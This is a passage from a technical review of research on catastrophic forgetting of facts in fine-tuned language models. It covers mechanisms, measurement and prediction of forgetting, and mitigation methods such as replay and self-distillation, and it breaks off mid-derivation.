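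At the start, both terms make the shift grow. The shared direction moves probability to the correct half of the vocabulary, so γ_sh is positive. The individual parts give high probability to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative, and a longer shift improves the predictions by reducing the effect of those parts. Once the predictions are in the correct half, γ_sh falls to nearly zero because the shared direction doesn't distinguish between answers within that half.

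Eventually the model learns the new facts one by one, and γ_ind becomes positive. A long shift then masks correct information, so gradient descent reduces the shift. The old facts' keys contain the same shared part, so their hidden states move back too, and recall of A returns. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α · γ_sh, which has no term that reduces the shift, and in the simulations A never recovered. A fuller version of the equation, which treats each new fact separately and uses the measured margins, matched the observed shift to within 1% of its range.

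The recovery is incomplete because the force that undoes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, and W₂ keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Each new fact also moves each old hidden state slightly, by an amount that depends on how similar their individual parts are. These movements differ between old facts, and nothing in the equations reverses them, so they build up into the slow erosion. When the model got a fact about A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

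Palit and colleagues separated the two effects by removing from W₁ only the part of its change that acts on μ. At the low point, this raised recall of A from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 updates, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, so some of the loss was now specific to individual facts. In another run, they blocked changes in the shared direction throughout training. This prevented the collapse but not the lasting loss. After 5,000 updates, recall of A was 45%, compared with 51% in an ordinary run.

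### Testing the mechanism in trained models

In the small Transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how fine-tuning had changed the answer scores for each fact about A, averaged the changes over all facts about the same attribute, and subtracted the average. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When they varied the learning rate and batch size, the low point fell anywhere between updates 34 and 100, but the model always knew 36–44% of the new facts by then, as expected if learning the new facts reverses the shift. With only 125 new people, however, the model knew 89% of the new facts at the low point, so the threshold isn't fixed.

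A pre-trained language model is a harder test, because its keys come from real text and nobody designed them to share a direction. Palit and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, a later OLMo model with one billion weights, and tracked its recall of 422 facts from pre-training. In separate runs, they taught it either facts about invented people, with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or facts about which company makes a real product. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

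They also edited the weights at each check. The update to a weight matrix is its current value minus its original value. Any such matrix is a sum of simpler ones, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output. Palit and colleagues subtracted the largest of these from the update to each of 112 matrices. If the common shift dominates the updates, this should remove much of it. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts. Recall during the two runs was:

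| New facts | Update | Old facts | Old facts, after the edit | New facts | New facts, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

With the invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed before the model had learned almost anything new, then partly recovered. At update 400 it was still less than half of its original level. With the products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name gives a clue to its maker, as a car's name suggests a car company, while an invented person's name gives no clue to the employer. The shared direction would therefore keep helping the model choose between the new answers about products,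 so training would not remove it.

The edit restored most of the lost facts in both runs. At update 400, it recovered 32 of the 49 points of recall lost with the invented people and 24 of the 32 lost with the products. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size did not change recall. The edited model must have kept these facts, since the subtraction was chosen without using them. Continued training would not have brought them back while they remained inaccessible, so a lack of spontaneous recovery is poor evidence of erasure.

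The edit also removed many of the new facts, but it gave a better combination of old and new facts than stopping training earlier. Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with an earlier stage of the unedited model, when it recalled the same share of the new facts. When both recalled 34% of the facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%.

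### How far the common shift goes

Palit and colleagues describe their minimal model as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data. They tested only one pre-trained model, and the invented people and the products differ in other ways besides how predictable the answers are. The old facts in all these tests came from pre-training, so the experiments don't show how well a recently taught fact survives when the shift makes it inaccessible.

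Knowledge can collapse rapidly even when the new answers come from the same list as the old ones. Zucchet and colleagues saw knowledge of the original people collapse within a few hundred updates, although the new people's universities and employers probably came from the same lists. Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline when old and new answers shared a list. The difference might come from the learning rate, which makes the collapse deeper, or from the number of new people.

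The mechanism does fit one result from teaching facts in turn. Training on one repeated sentence makes the new answers about as concentrated as they can be, and models taught this way often answered questions about earlier facts with a later fact. O'Neill and colleagues also report that 24 updates on a repeated sentence change the weights more in total than 24 on varied examples. A large shift towards the latest answer could therefore account for much of the difference between 1% and 46% retention. Each new fact would renew the shift, so earlier facts would be unlikely to return. Removing the largest direction from the accumulated updates and asking the questions again would test this.

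### Gains and losses from epoch to epoch

The thousands of articles that Mousavi and colleagues used contain every kind of name and word, so the collection has no obvious counterpart to B's list. Palit and colleagues' results would then point to slow erosion rather than a sudden collapse, and OLMo's gradual decline looks like erosion. LLaMA 8B's sudden drop in the fourth epoch, almost fully reversed in the fifth, looks more like a temporary loss of access to facts about many entities at once. But the model trained on all the articles again in the fifth epoch, so it could have relearned the facts.

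Fine-tuning can also make old facts more accessible. In the first 25 to 30 updates on new facts, OLMo 2's recall of old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. For every fact it gained, the correct answer already ranked above the other possible answers but below some continuation that wasn't an answer. Training on documents full of facts made answers in general more likely. Some of OLMo's first-epoch gains on the Wikipedia articles may be of this kind, in which case those gains were not new facts that it could later lose.

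The multiple-choice results give a more direct reason to suspect access problems. Social IQA, a test of social reasoning, has three options per question, so guessing gives about 33%. LLaMA 1B scored 59% on it before training and as low as 21% during training with entity tags. With only 100 questions, one low score out of many could be chance. But the same checkpoint also scored 21% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 1,400 four-option questions. That is about 3.5 standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that has lost all its knowledge should still score about 25%, so something else must have lowered the score.

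The most likely cause is that the model stopped answering in the required format. The prompt asks for a single letter, and Mousavi and colleagues grade the first A, B, C or D in the output (only A to C for Social IQA). If the search has no other conditions, the reply "Answer: C" counts as A, because "Answer" starts with A. A reply with none of the letters counts as wrong. Training on articles without any questions could easily produce replies in the wrong format. In *InstructReplay*, fine-tuning on short answers raised the share of replies with no extractable answer from 6% to 45% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

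In another example, from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned models seemed to have lost commonsense knowledge, with a drop of 3.0 points in the headline result. When the models answered the same 300 questions with only a letter, that loss became a gain of 1.7 points. But the letter-only format also put the original model below chance on a logic test, at 29.6% against 33%. No single format is reliable for every test, and a model can score below chance without fine-tuning. LLaMA 1B, however, had scored well above chance with the same prompt before training, so in its case training must have changed how it responded.

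This doesn't establish that the model's factual recall suffered from the same problem. LLaMA 1B's recall rose under plain LoRA while its multiple-choice scores fell to the level of guessing, so it could still give short factual answers. OLMo's multiple-choice average fell early, while its recall was above its starting level, then held steady as recall declined. If a growing failure to follow instructions had caused that decline, the multiple-choice average should have kept falling too. The objection is strongest for LLaMA 1B's run of 100 epochs, in which recall fell below its original level and the multiple-choice average dropped below 30%, close to the 29% expected from guessing. Repeating pages that contain the answers seems more likely to have damaged the model's ability to answer questions than to have erased so many old facts.

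Zheng and colleagues' recovery test could show whether forgotten facts are erased or only inaccessible. A researcher would take a checkpoint at which the model has forgotten some entities, train it briefly on questions about half of the 100 entities, and test it on the other half, then swap the halves. The original model would get the same question training as a control. The comparison should use only probes that the original model fails and whose answers are in the 2025 articles, since otherwise old knowledge could explain the recovery. If the checkpoint recovers forgotten facts that the control can't produce, its weights still contained them, and the forgetting was spurious.

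If the model does no better than the control, overwriting becomes much more likely, though a trace too weak to affect the answers could remain. Measuring the margin of each correct answer before and after the question training would help detect such a trace. Having the model finish the original sentences from the articles, as in Calderon and colleagues' test, would be a second check that doesn't depend on its ability to answer questions.

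## Which facts last, and whether this can be predicted

A model loses some facts much sooner than others it learned from the same text. One possible reason is that some subjects appeared more often in its original training text. Mousavi and colleagues call an entity's frequency in that text "the strongest predictor" of whether a model acquires or retains updated knowledge about it, but their tables suggest that frequency mostly predicts what the model already knew.

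### Famous and slightly less famous entities

None of the 100 people and places in the comparison is obscure, even in the low-frequency group. The high-frequency group includes Barack Obama and France. The low-frequency group includes Michelle Obama, Rafael Nadal and the Central African Republic, and every entity in it appears in at least 1,000 documents of OLMo's training text. The comparison therefore can't show how models learn about subjects that rarely appear in their training text.

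Average recall in the two groups was:

| | Before training, high / low | Best checkpoint, high / low | Correct document in prompt, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% / 33% | 56% / 42% | 64% / 61% |
| LLaMA 8B | 60% / 44% | 63% / 47% | 67% / 70% |
| LLaMA 1B | 38% / 22% | 50% / 33% | 62% / 58% |

Before training, the gap between the groups was 16 points in all three models. Both groups had gained about the same amount by the best checkpoint. Their losses were also similar, since OLMo finished ten epochs of plain LoRA six points below its starting level in each group.

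Frequency looks more important when Mousavi and colleagues count entities above the 60% threshold. In OLMo, the average high-frequency entity starts 11 points below the threshold and the average low-frequency one 27 points below, so an equal gain moves many more high-frequency entities above it. Entities near the threshold are also more likely to move back and forth across it. This may be why they saw repeated acquisition-forgetting cycles among the high-frequency entities and little learning among the others.

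The claim does hold in the sense that the models learned a smaller share of what they were missing about the low-frequency entities. With the right document in the prompt, both groups reach similar recall, so the models had more to learn about the low-frequency group. At its best checkpoint, OLMo had gained 7 of the 15 available points on the high-frequency group and 9 of the 28 on the low-frequency group. For LLaMA 8B, the figures were 3 of 7 and 3 of 26.

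### Frequent facts in pre-training

Gottesman and colleagues measured frequency more precisely by labelling the entities in every passage of their training text, including those referred to only as "he" or "the team". They tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 updates and, for each fact, counted the passages seen between tests that mentioned both its subject and its answer.

The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, and it learned 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer. Part of the higher forgetting may arise because the model knew more of the frequent facts and so had more to forget. For example, if a model knows 60% of the frequent facts and 5% of the rare ones, and loses a tenth of what it knows in each group, it forgets 6% of all frequent facts and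 0.5% of all rare ones. Dividing each group's losses by the number of facts known at the start of the interval would show whether frequent facts are less stable.

Another of their tests suggests that frequent facts are more stable. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the model then repeated it. The model did so less often when the subject and the true answer had frequently appeared together in training, and more often for facts it had switched between getting right and wrong across earlier checkpoints. Both results would make sense if frequent facts have large margins and unstable ones have small margins, though a false sentence in the prompt affects a model differently from a change to its weights.

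How a fact is mentioned seems to matter too. Among facts that each appeared in more than 1,000 passages, those the model answered correctly had more often appeared with both entities named explicitly. This is only a correlation, and the rarest facts showed no such difference.

### Facts a model half knows

Asking a model questions measures what it knows more directly than counting how often a subject appears in its training text. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked each question many times, with different examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When they trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6%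 at an early checkpoint to 55.8% by the end.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeats this kind of experiment with newer models and separates the effect of new facts from the effect of fine-tuning itself. In one model, accuracy on highly known facts left out of training peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy on the left-out facts stayed at about 96%. Learning many new facts can therefore make a model get wrong even facts it always got right before.

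Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also used their run of 20 epochs on 800 medical terms to test whether LLaMA 3.1 8B learns a fact faster if it already half knows it. The terms come from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease, in which "ataxia" has the code HP:0001251. Before training, the model gave the right code for 22 terms, or 2.8%. To find codes it half knew, they sampled 50 answers per term from the model and counted the term as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right.

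By the end of training, the model had given the right code at least once for 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. Among these terms, the first right answer came after an average of 2.9 epochs for those with latent knowledge and 11.4 epochs for the others. Terms for which at least a tenth of the random answers were right took only one epoch on average.

The share for all 800 terms was 71.9%, so only about 60 of them can have had latent knowledge. The model had therefore shown no sign of knowing roughly nine in ten of the codes it learned. It may still have partly known some of these, because if each random answer has a 1% chance of being right, 50 answers will all be wrong about 61% of the time.

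### What a hazard ratio means

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi report the effect of latent knowledge as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that the model learns a term in a given epoch if it hasn't learned it already. The hazard for terms with latent knowledge was 2.72 times the hazard for terms without it (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 3.73). If the model had a 10% chance per epoch of learning a term without latent knowledge, it would have about a 27% chance of learning one with it. After five epochs, it would have learned about 41% of the terms without latent knowledge and 79% of those with it.

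They also found a hazard ratio of 2.42 for each standard deviation increase in the number of diseases that experts had linked to a term, a rough measure of how much people write about it. They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but its ratio isn't directly comparable because latent knowledge is either present or absent. A term whose number of links is two standard deviations above average would have 2.42², or about 5.9, times the hazard of an average term.

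The method assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout training, but checks showed that it did not. The model learned half-known terms fastest in the second epoch and learned no more of them after about the tenth, while it was still learning other terms in the twentieth. The ratio of 2.72 is an average over training, and the ratio was probably higher in the early epochs.

### Known terms that the model lost

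In a second experiment, which measured losses, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, and held back another 400. At the start, the model gave the correct code for 43 of the 800 terms, 22 in the training half and 21 in the other half. It gave a wrong code for 24 of those 43 in at least one later check. The 24 include any terms that the model afterwards got right again.

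These were the hazard ratios for losing a term, where a value below 1 means a lower risk:

| | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Term was in the training data | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Latent knowledge | 0.86 | 0.16 to 4.65 |
| Frequency of the code in medical papers | 0.33 | 0.10 to 1.16 |
| Expert links to genes and proteins | 0.62 | 0.27 to 1.42 |

Keeping a term in training cut the risk of losing it by about 90%. The model saw those terms again in every epoch, so the result shows that rehearsal works, but not how long the terms would have lasted once training on them stopped.

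The other three results are inconclusive. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi report no evidence that latent knowledge protects a term, but the interval runs from a sixth of the risk to nearly five times the risk. Twenty-four losses are too few to separate the effects of several predictors, and the assumption of a constant ratio failed here too. Latent knowledge is also a poor measure for terms the model already gets right, because 50 random answers would include the correct code for nearly all of them. The share of the 50 that were correct would better distinguish firm from shaky knowledge.

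### Measuring the distance to a loss

Su and Zhang measured how close each fact was to being lost, rather than what kind of fact lasts. They taught a model 320 invented associations, each linking an entity to one of four labels, and chose 64 of them to protect. They then trained the model on 128 new associations for 40 updates. In other runs, the protected facts were true ones that the model already knew, and the training data contained false claims about other subjects. They used the first run as a reference for the repeat runs, which changed only the order of the data.

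To predict which facts the repeat runs would lose, they measured how sensitive each margin was to small changes in the weights. At some point in the reference run, they nudged the weights in one of eight directions, replayed the remaining updates exactly and recorded how far the margin moved. They call these measurements response coefficients and used them to build a first-order model, in which doubling a nudge doubles its effect. For small nudges, predicted and measured changes in the margin correlated at 0.974 to 0.998 across six language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

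Five preregistered predictions about forgetting, all based on this first-order model, nevertheless failed. Forgetting a fact requires a far larger change in the weights than the small ones on which the model had been tested. In the smallest language model, a typical fact had a margin of 0.71, which fell by about 0.50 for each unit of change in the weights, so losing the fact would take a change of about 1.4 units. The first-order model had been checked only up to 0.08. The random variation in one run of 40 updates already adds up to about 0.77.

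### A bound on the chance of forgetting

Su and Zhang then tried only to put an upper limit on the chance that a fact is lost. They treat each repeat run as the reference run plus noise. A different data order produces slightly different updates, and each difference raises or lowers the fact's margin a little. They cap the size of every update, so no single change can be large, and random changes partly cancel. David Freedman's 1975 inequality limits the chance that these changes ever add up to more than a given amount.

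The distance here is how far the fact's margin stays above zero in the reference run. But a fact's sensitivity can change during training, which makes the pushes harder to predict. Su and Zhang therefore calculate the largest effect this could have and subtract it from the distance. In symbols:

chance of forgetting ≤ exp( −(a − R)² / (2V + 2c(a − R)/3) )

- a is the lowest margin in the reference run, minus 0.01.
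- R is the largest effect that the change in response coefficients could have on the margin.
- V is the estimated variance of all the pushes together, doubled for safety.
- c is the largest possible size of one push.

The formula applies only if R is smaller than a. Suppose a is 1.0, V is 0.05 and c is 0.1. If the fact's sensitivity never changes, R is 0 and the chance of forgetting is at most 0.25%. The limit rises to 1.5% if R is 0.2 and to 28% if R is 0.6.

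Su and Zhang call a fact certified if its limit is below 5%. They tested the formula in 112 conditions, which differed in the model, the facts, the learning rate and the random seed:

| | Share of facts certified | Conditions where the limit failed | Losses among certified facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring R | 81% | 14 | 344 in 118,928 tests |
| Including R | 24% | 0 | 0 in 34,256 tests |

Each test is one fact in one repeat run. Without R, the limit failed on 34 facts, all of which had R at least as large as a. The model lost no fact with R smaller than a in any run. Most facts with R at least as large as a also survived, so a large R signals a risk of loss but doesn't mean the fact will be lost. The chance of a loss rose with the ratio of R to a, and when R was at least 16 times a, the model lost 63% of the facts in at least one run.

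They noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results, then tested it in 43 new conditions. The full limit held in all of them. The simpler limit failed on only three facts, so most of the evidence about where it fails comes from the earlier data. The mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order model, so success on the real model is an experimental finding.

This method takes a lot of compute. It requires a complete reference run, plus measurements that take as much compute as 38 further runs for 40 updates, or 68 for 80 updates. By comparison, repeating the training 59 times without losing a fact would support the same 5% limit with 95% confidence. The method also leaves out any fact lost in the reference run, and it depends on plain gradient descent. With Adam, the response to a nudge stopped being proportional to the nudge after about ten updates, and Mousavi and colleagues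 used a version of Adam for thousands of updates per epoch.

A simpler measure, the margin in the reference run, may be enough to decide which facts are most at risk. It ranked facts by risk better than the limit that ignores R in five of the six conditions where Su and Zhang compared them. However, it only ranks facts and doesn't give probabilities.

### Text that is forgotten whatever comes next

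Su and Zhang's measurements apply to one set of new facts at a time. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, asked whether a model forgets the same things whatever it learns next. They fine-tuned OLMo separately on each of 85 tasks. After each one, they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting about 140,000 passages from its original training text. This gave them a table with a row for each task and a column for each passage. The simplest pattern such a table could follow is:

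forgetting of passage j after task i ≈ αᵢ · βⱼ

Here αᵢ measures how damaging the task is, and βⱼ measures how fragile the passage is. This formula alone accounted for more than half of the variation in the table. Adding two more products of the same form raised the share to more than 69%. So some passages are, to a large extent, fragile regardless of what the model learns next. But the pattern was weaker in newer models. In a comparison using 19 tasks, three products accounted for over 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in OLMo 2.

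The similarity between a task and a passage was a poor predictor of forgetting. Measures of text similarity had correlations below 0.25 with forgetting, and products of gradients had correlations below 0.1. Forgetting after one task predicted forgetting after another much better, with average correlations of 0.40 in the larger OLMo model and 0.58 in the smaller one.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on invented towns, where similar names did more damage. That experiment compared large sets of names that differed mainly in how similar they were to real ones, whereas Jin and Ren compared ordinary tasks and passages, which differ in many other ways that could hide the effect. Gradient products may also fail to predict forgetting because they estimate the effect of a single small step. O'Neill and colleagues found that gradient products predicted the immediate effect of an update well,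 but not what the model had forgotten many updates later.

Jin and Ren used the table to predict forgetting after a new task. They measured forgetting on 30 examples and estimated the rest, much as a recommendation system estimates someone's taste in films from a few ratings. In one test, they predicted which questions an instruction-trained OLMo would no longer answer correctly. Their method's F1 score, which combines the share of lost answers it found with the share of its predicted losses that were real, was 58 out of 100, compared with 6 for random guessing. A simpler method, which adds one number for the task to one for the question, scored 56, so most of the success came from knowing which questions were easily forgotten. Both methods scored only 43 or 44 on unfamiliar kinds of task.

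Jin and Ren don't explain what makes a question or passage fragile. A small margin is an obvious possible explanation for the fragile questions. The fragile passages are harder to interpret, because a model can get worse at predicting a text without losing any of the facts in it.

### Why a head start doesn't make a fact last

Latent knowledge speeds up learning because the right answer is already close to the model's first choice. But it may have little effect on how long the fact lasts, because training strengthens a fact less and less as the model learns it.

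Suppose two facts each have one rival answer, and each exposure raises the margin by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer. One fact starts with a margin of −1 and the other with −5. The model gets the first right after two exposures and the second after six. After twenty exposures, their margins are 2.9 and 2.6. The gap between them has almost disappeared, so later training would be about equally likely to make the model forget either fact.

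While the model is learning a fact, the useful predictors are therefore how close it already is to the right answer and how much each exposure adds, which depends partly on the wording. Once training on the fact stops, the risk of losing it depends on its margin at that point, whether it comes up again, and what the model learns next. Later training may also explain why the odd passage about clouds that graze like sheep outlasted a mundane one, since ordinary text contains little that resembles the odd passage.

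How often a model sees a fact can affect both whether it learns the fact and whether it later loses it. A pre-training fact that fine-tuning never repeats starts with the margin it had at the end of pre-training, which is probably larger if the model saw the fact often. If fine-tuning does repeat the fact, the new exposures may matter more than the earlier ones.

When the right answer and a rival are nearly tied, the model's answer can also change without training on that fact. Among the Gene Ontology terms that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi held back, the model initially got 379 wrong. It gave the right code for 22 of them at some point during training on the other terms, and latent knowledge raised the hazard of this nearly 14-fold. Small changes in the weights can move the right answer ahead of its rival, and later changes can move it back. The facts a model is most likely to gain in one epoch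 may therefore be among those it is most likely to lose in the next.

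## Training methods that preserve new facts

A method that seems to prevent forgetting may only be preventing learning. In *RoCo-ACE*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) taught recent news and unfamiliar entities to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that reads images and text. Before training, it answered 16.4% of questions about this material correctly. KeepLoRA, a version of LoRA that restricts its updates to protect existing abilities, raised this accuracy only to 17.3%, while the average score on six general tests fell slightly, from 57.2 to 56.6. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new material to 20.1% but cut the general average to 31.8.

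Methods also differ in what they protect, which may be facts from pre-training, facts learned earlier in the same fine-tuning, or only general skills. Most are designed to preserve what the model learned before fine-tuning. Few experiments test whether facts learned at the start of fine-tuning remain at the end.

### Replaying text the model wrote itself

The simplest protection is replay, which means continuing to train on old data alongside the new. The original training text is often secret or too large to reuse, so Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, let the model write a substitute. They freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sample text from it, and add a second term to the loss:

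L = L(new data) + λ · L(replayed text)

In one experiment, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, it forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one, but it kept them all when training also included replay, meaning examples of the earlier tasks generated by a frozen copy of the model. In a second experiment, a model with 205 million weights was trained on 30 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replay removed most of the forgetting, and text generated by the model worked as well as real pre-training text.

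Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by loss and by scores on whole tasks or benchmarks, not by testing individual facts. Loss can improve while a model loses facts, as happened with OLMo. A few million tokens of replayed text can also cover only a small share of the facts a large model has learned.

Replay might protect even facts that the replayed text doesn't mention. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, one common shift made a group of old facts inaccessible at once. Training on text about some of those facts should correct the shift for the others too. They also saw a slow erosion that differs for each fact. To prevent that, replay would probably have to include the fact itself or a very similar one.

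### Why the KL penalty matches next-token training

The replay term can take two forms. One is the usual next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is a KL penalty like those of Mousavi and colleagues, with the frozen copy as the reference model. If π is the frozen model, θ the current one, and x a text sampled from π, then:

KL(π ‖ θ) = average of [log π(x) − log θ(x)]

Because π is frozen, log π(x) is fixed, and training can reduce the KL only by raising the average of log θ(x). Next-token training on the same text raises the same average, so the two forms push the weights in the same direction on average.

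Next-token replay is noisier than the KL penalty. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, the frozen model gives "melts" a probability of 0.6 and "freezes" 0.4, and the current model still gives the same ones. The KL penalty is zero there and doesn't change the weights. Next-token training raises the probability of whichever word was sampled, and these updates cancel out only over many samples. In the mathematics experiment, the model forgot slightly more with next-token replay than with the KL penalty.

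Next-token training on replayed text is equivalent to the KL penalty only when the frozen model wrote the text. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, and replayed text from OLMo 3's training collection in place of Llama's own. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, but next-token training on the substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was also learning a second unfamiliar collection.

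### Choosing what to replay

An instruction-trained model normally answers a user, but Llama wrote articles, stories and code when Marek and colleagues gave it only the marker that opens a text. When they fine-tuned Llama with a KL penalty on this text, it kept nearly all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

*InstructReplay* tests the same idea against alternatives by fine-tuning three models with about 3 to 4 billion weights on question-answer pairs about engineering or recent biomedical research. In ordinary fine-tuning, the models picked up the short style of the training answers, and their typical reply to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20. Fine-tuning mostly damaged how the models answered rather than what they knew. Scores on tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while accuracy on MMLU, scored from the probabilities of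 the options, fell by only 0.4.

The remedy is to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once, then apply a KL penalty to those answers during fine-tuning. Averaged over the three models and two subjects, the results in percentage points were:

| Replayed text | Gain on new facts | Fall on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new training answers, KL penalty | 14.0 | 20.6 |
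| Text written after an opening marker, KL penalty | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to the instructions, next-token loss | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| The model's own answers, next-token loss | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| The model's own answers, KL penalty | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Models trained with every version of replay learned about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, so replay did not reduce forgetting by blocking learning. LoRA without replay halved the drop in general test scores to 13.7 points, but scores on the new facts rose by only 5.1 points.

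The weaker result for text written after an opening marker is consistent with the Verilog experiment. In *InstructReplay*, the loss with that text was only 0.8 points on MMLU. The larger losses were in following instructions and programming, which the Verilog experiment didn't test. Such text seems to be enough to preserve scores on knowledge tests, but not the ability to follow instructions or program.

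These results also don't show that replaying answers preserves facts. The MMLU score fell by 1.3 points with the best version of replay, slightly more than without replay. The 300 updates covered each of the 9,600 training pairs just once, and the tests came at the end, so the experiment can't show whether a new fact would survive further epochs.

### Replaying questions about facts just taught

Random text from a model will almost never mention a fact it learned an hour ago, so *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) protects new facts by keeping a list of questions about them. When a new fact arrives, a frozen copy of the model reads it in the prompt, writes questions about it and answers them. The model in training learns to match the copy's predictions and internal states without seeing the fact in its own prompt. At the same time, it practises the questions about earlier facts, using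 its own answers from just before the update as targets.

Each update trains only newly added feed-forward weights. One version adds one unit to every feed-forward layer, and the other adds a rank-1 adapter to each existing feed-forward matrix.

Zhang and colleagues taught 50 facts in a fixed order to Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, and repeated the run with three random seeds. Their main score is the share of the prompt's benefit that remains without the prompt:

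score = (accuracy after training − accuracy before) / (accuracy with the fact in the prompt − accuracy before)

Averaged over the 50 facts, it was:

| Method | Just after each fact's own update | After all 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| New units | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| Rank-1 adapters | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| WISE | 52.0% | 28.0% |

ROME had the highest final score of the older editing methods, at 28.5%. Several others lost little after each update, but only because they had learned little. Text generation had also broken down, with between 86% and 91% of the replies from ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a fine-tuning baseline ending in repetition or running to the length limit.

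This result depended on replay. Zhang and colleagues followed each of the first 25 facts through 25 later updates. With replay, the model with new units and the one with rank-1 adapters both still answered over 96% of direct and reworded questions correctly. Without it, they answered 40.5% and 8.0% correctly, respectively, although every weight used to teach the earlier facts stayed frozen. The weights trained later also act on questions about earlier facts, so the answers can change even when the old weights don't.

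Once the model has lost a fact, replaying its current answers would teach it to keep the wrong answer. This can't have happened often over 50 facts, since storing the original answers as well changed the final score by less than a point. A longer sequence of facts would give errors more time to build up.

Both versions also retained the facts better than the ability to use them. At the end, both answered about 95% of direct questions correctly, but only 49.4% (new units) and 30.7% (rank-1 adapters) of questions that required a further inference. Most of that gap was already present just after teaching, when the scores on the inference questions were 52.4% and 36.1%.

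In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill and colleagues found that teaching later facts with varied examples also helps a model retain earlier ones. Unlike replay, this method doesn't require storing anything about the earlier facts.

### Penalising changes to the model's answers

A KL penalty can also be computed on the new training data, without replayed text. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* uses such a penalty, called self-distillation, to preserve facts learned in pre-training. It aims to prevent the loss mentioned earlier, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on known facts held out of training fell by about 15 points when the model learned 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones.

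The remedy starts with one epoch on the known facts alone, which teaches the question format. A frozen copy of the model at that point becomes the teacher. Training then continues on all 16,000 facts, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions. The study compares this with penalties on changes to the weights, including elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes most heavily for the weights that matter most to old answers:

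| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| The same, much stronger | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Only attention layers trained | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation was the only method that learned most of the new facts while keeping accuracy on held-out facts above 90%. That accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak. Results were similar in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where held-out accuracy ended at about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% without it.

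The penalty helped even more with facts that the model had known less reliably. Ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy from about 64% to 43% on facts the model had answered correctly only with some prompts, while self-distillation kept it at 58%. One would expect this if these facts had small margins. But accuracy on facts the model barely knew fell from around 16% to about 5% when it trained on known facts alone, so leaving out new facts doesn't protect everything the model already knows.

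A penalty on the new data works here but did little in *InstructReplay*, probably because the data here was more like the test questions. Half of the data in the self-distillation experiment consisted of known facts of the same four types as the held-out facts in the test. In *InstructReplay*, the penalty covered short factual answers, while the tests involved writing letters, solving mathematics problems, and writing programs.

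### How strongly the penalty can hold an old answer

On a new fact, the penalty and the training data pull in opposite directions, because the teacher doesn't know the answer. If q is the teacher's probability for an answer, and the model is free to set its own probability p at that point, the combined loss is lowest when:

p(correct answer) = (1 + λq) / (1 + λ)

p(any other answer) = λq / (1 + λ)

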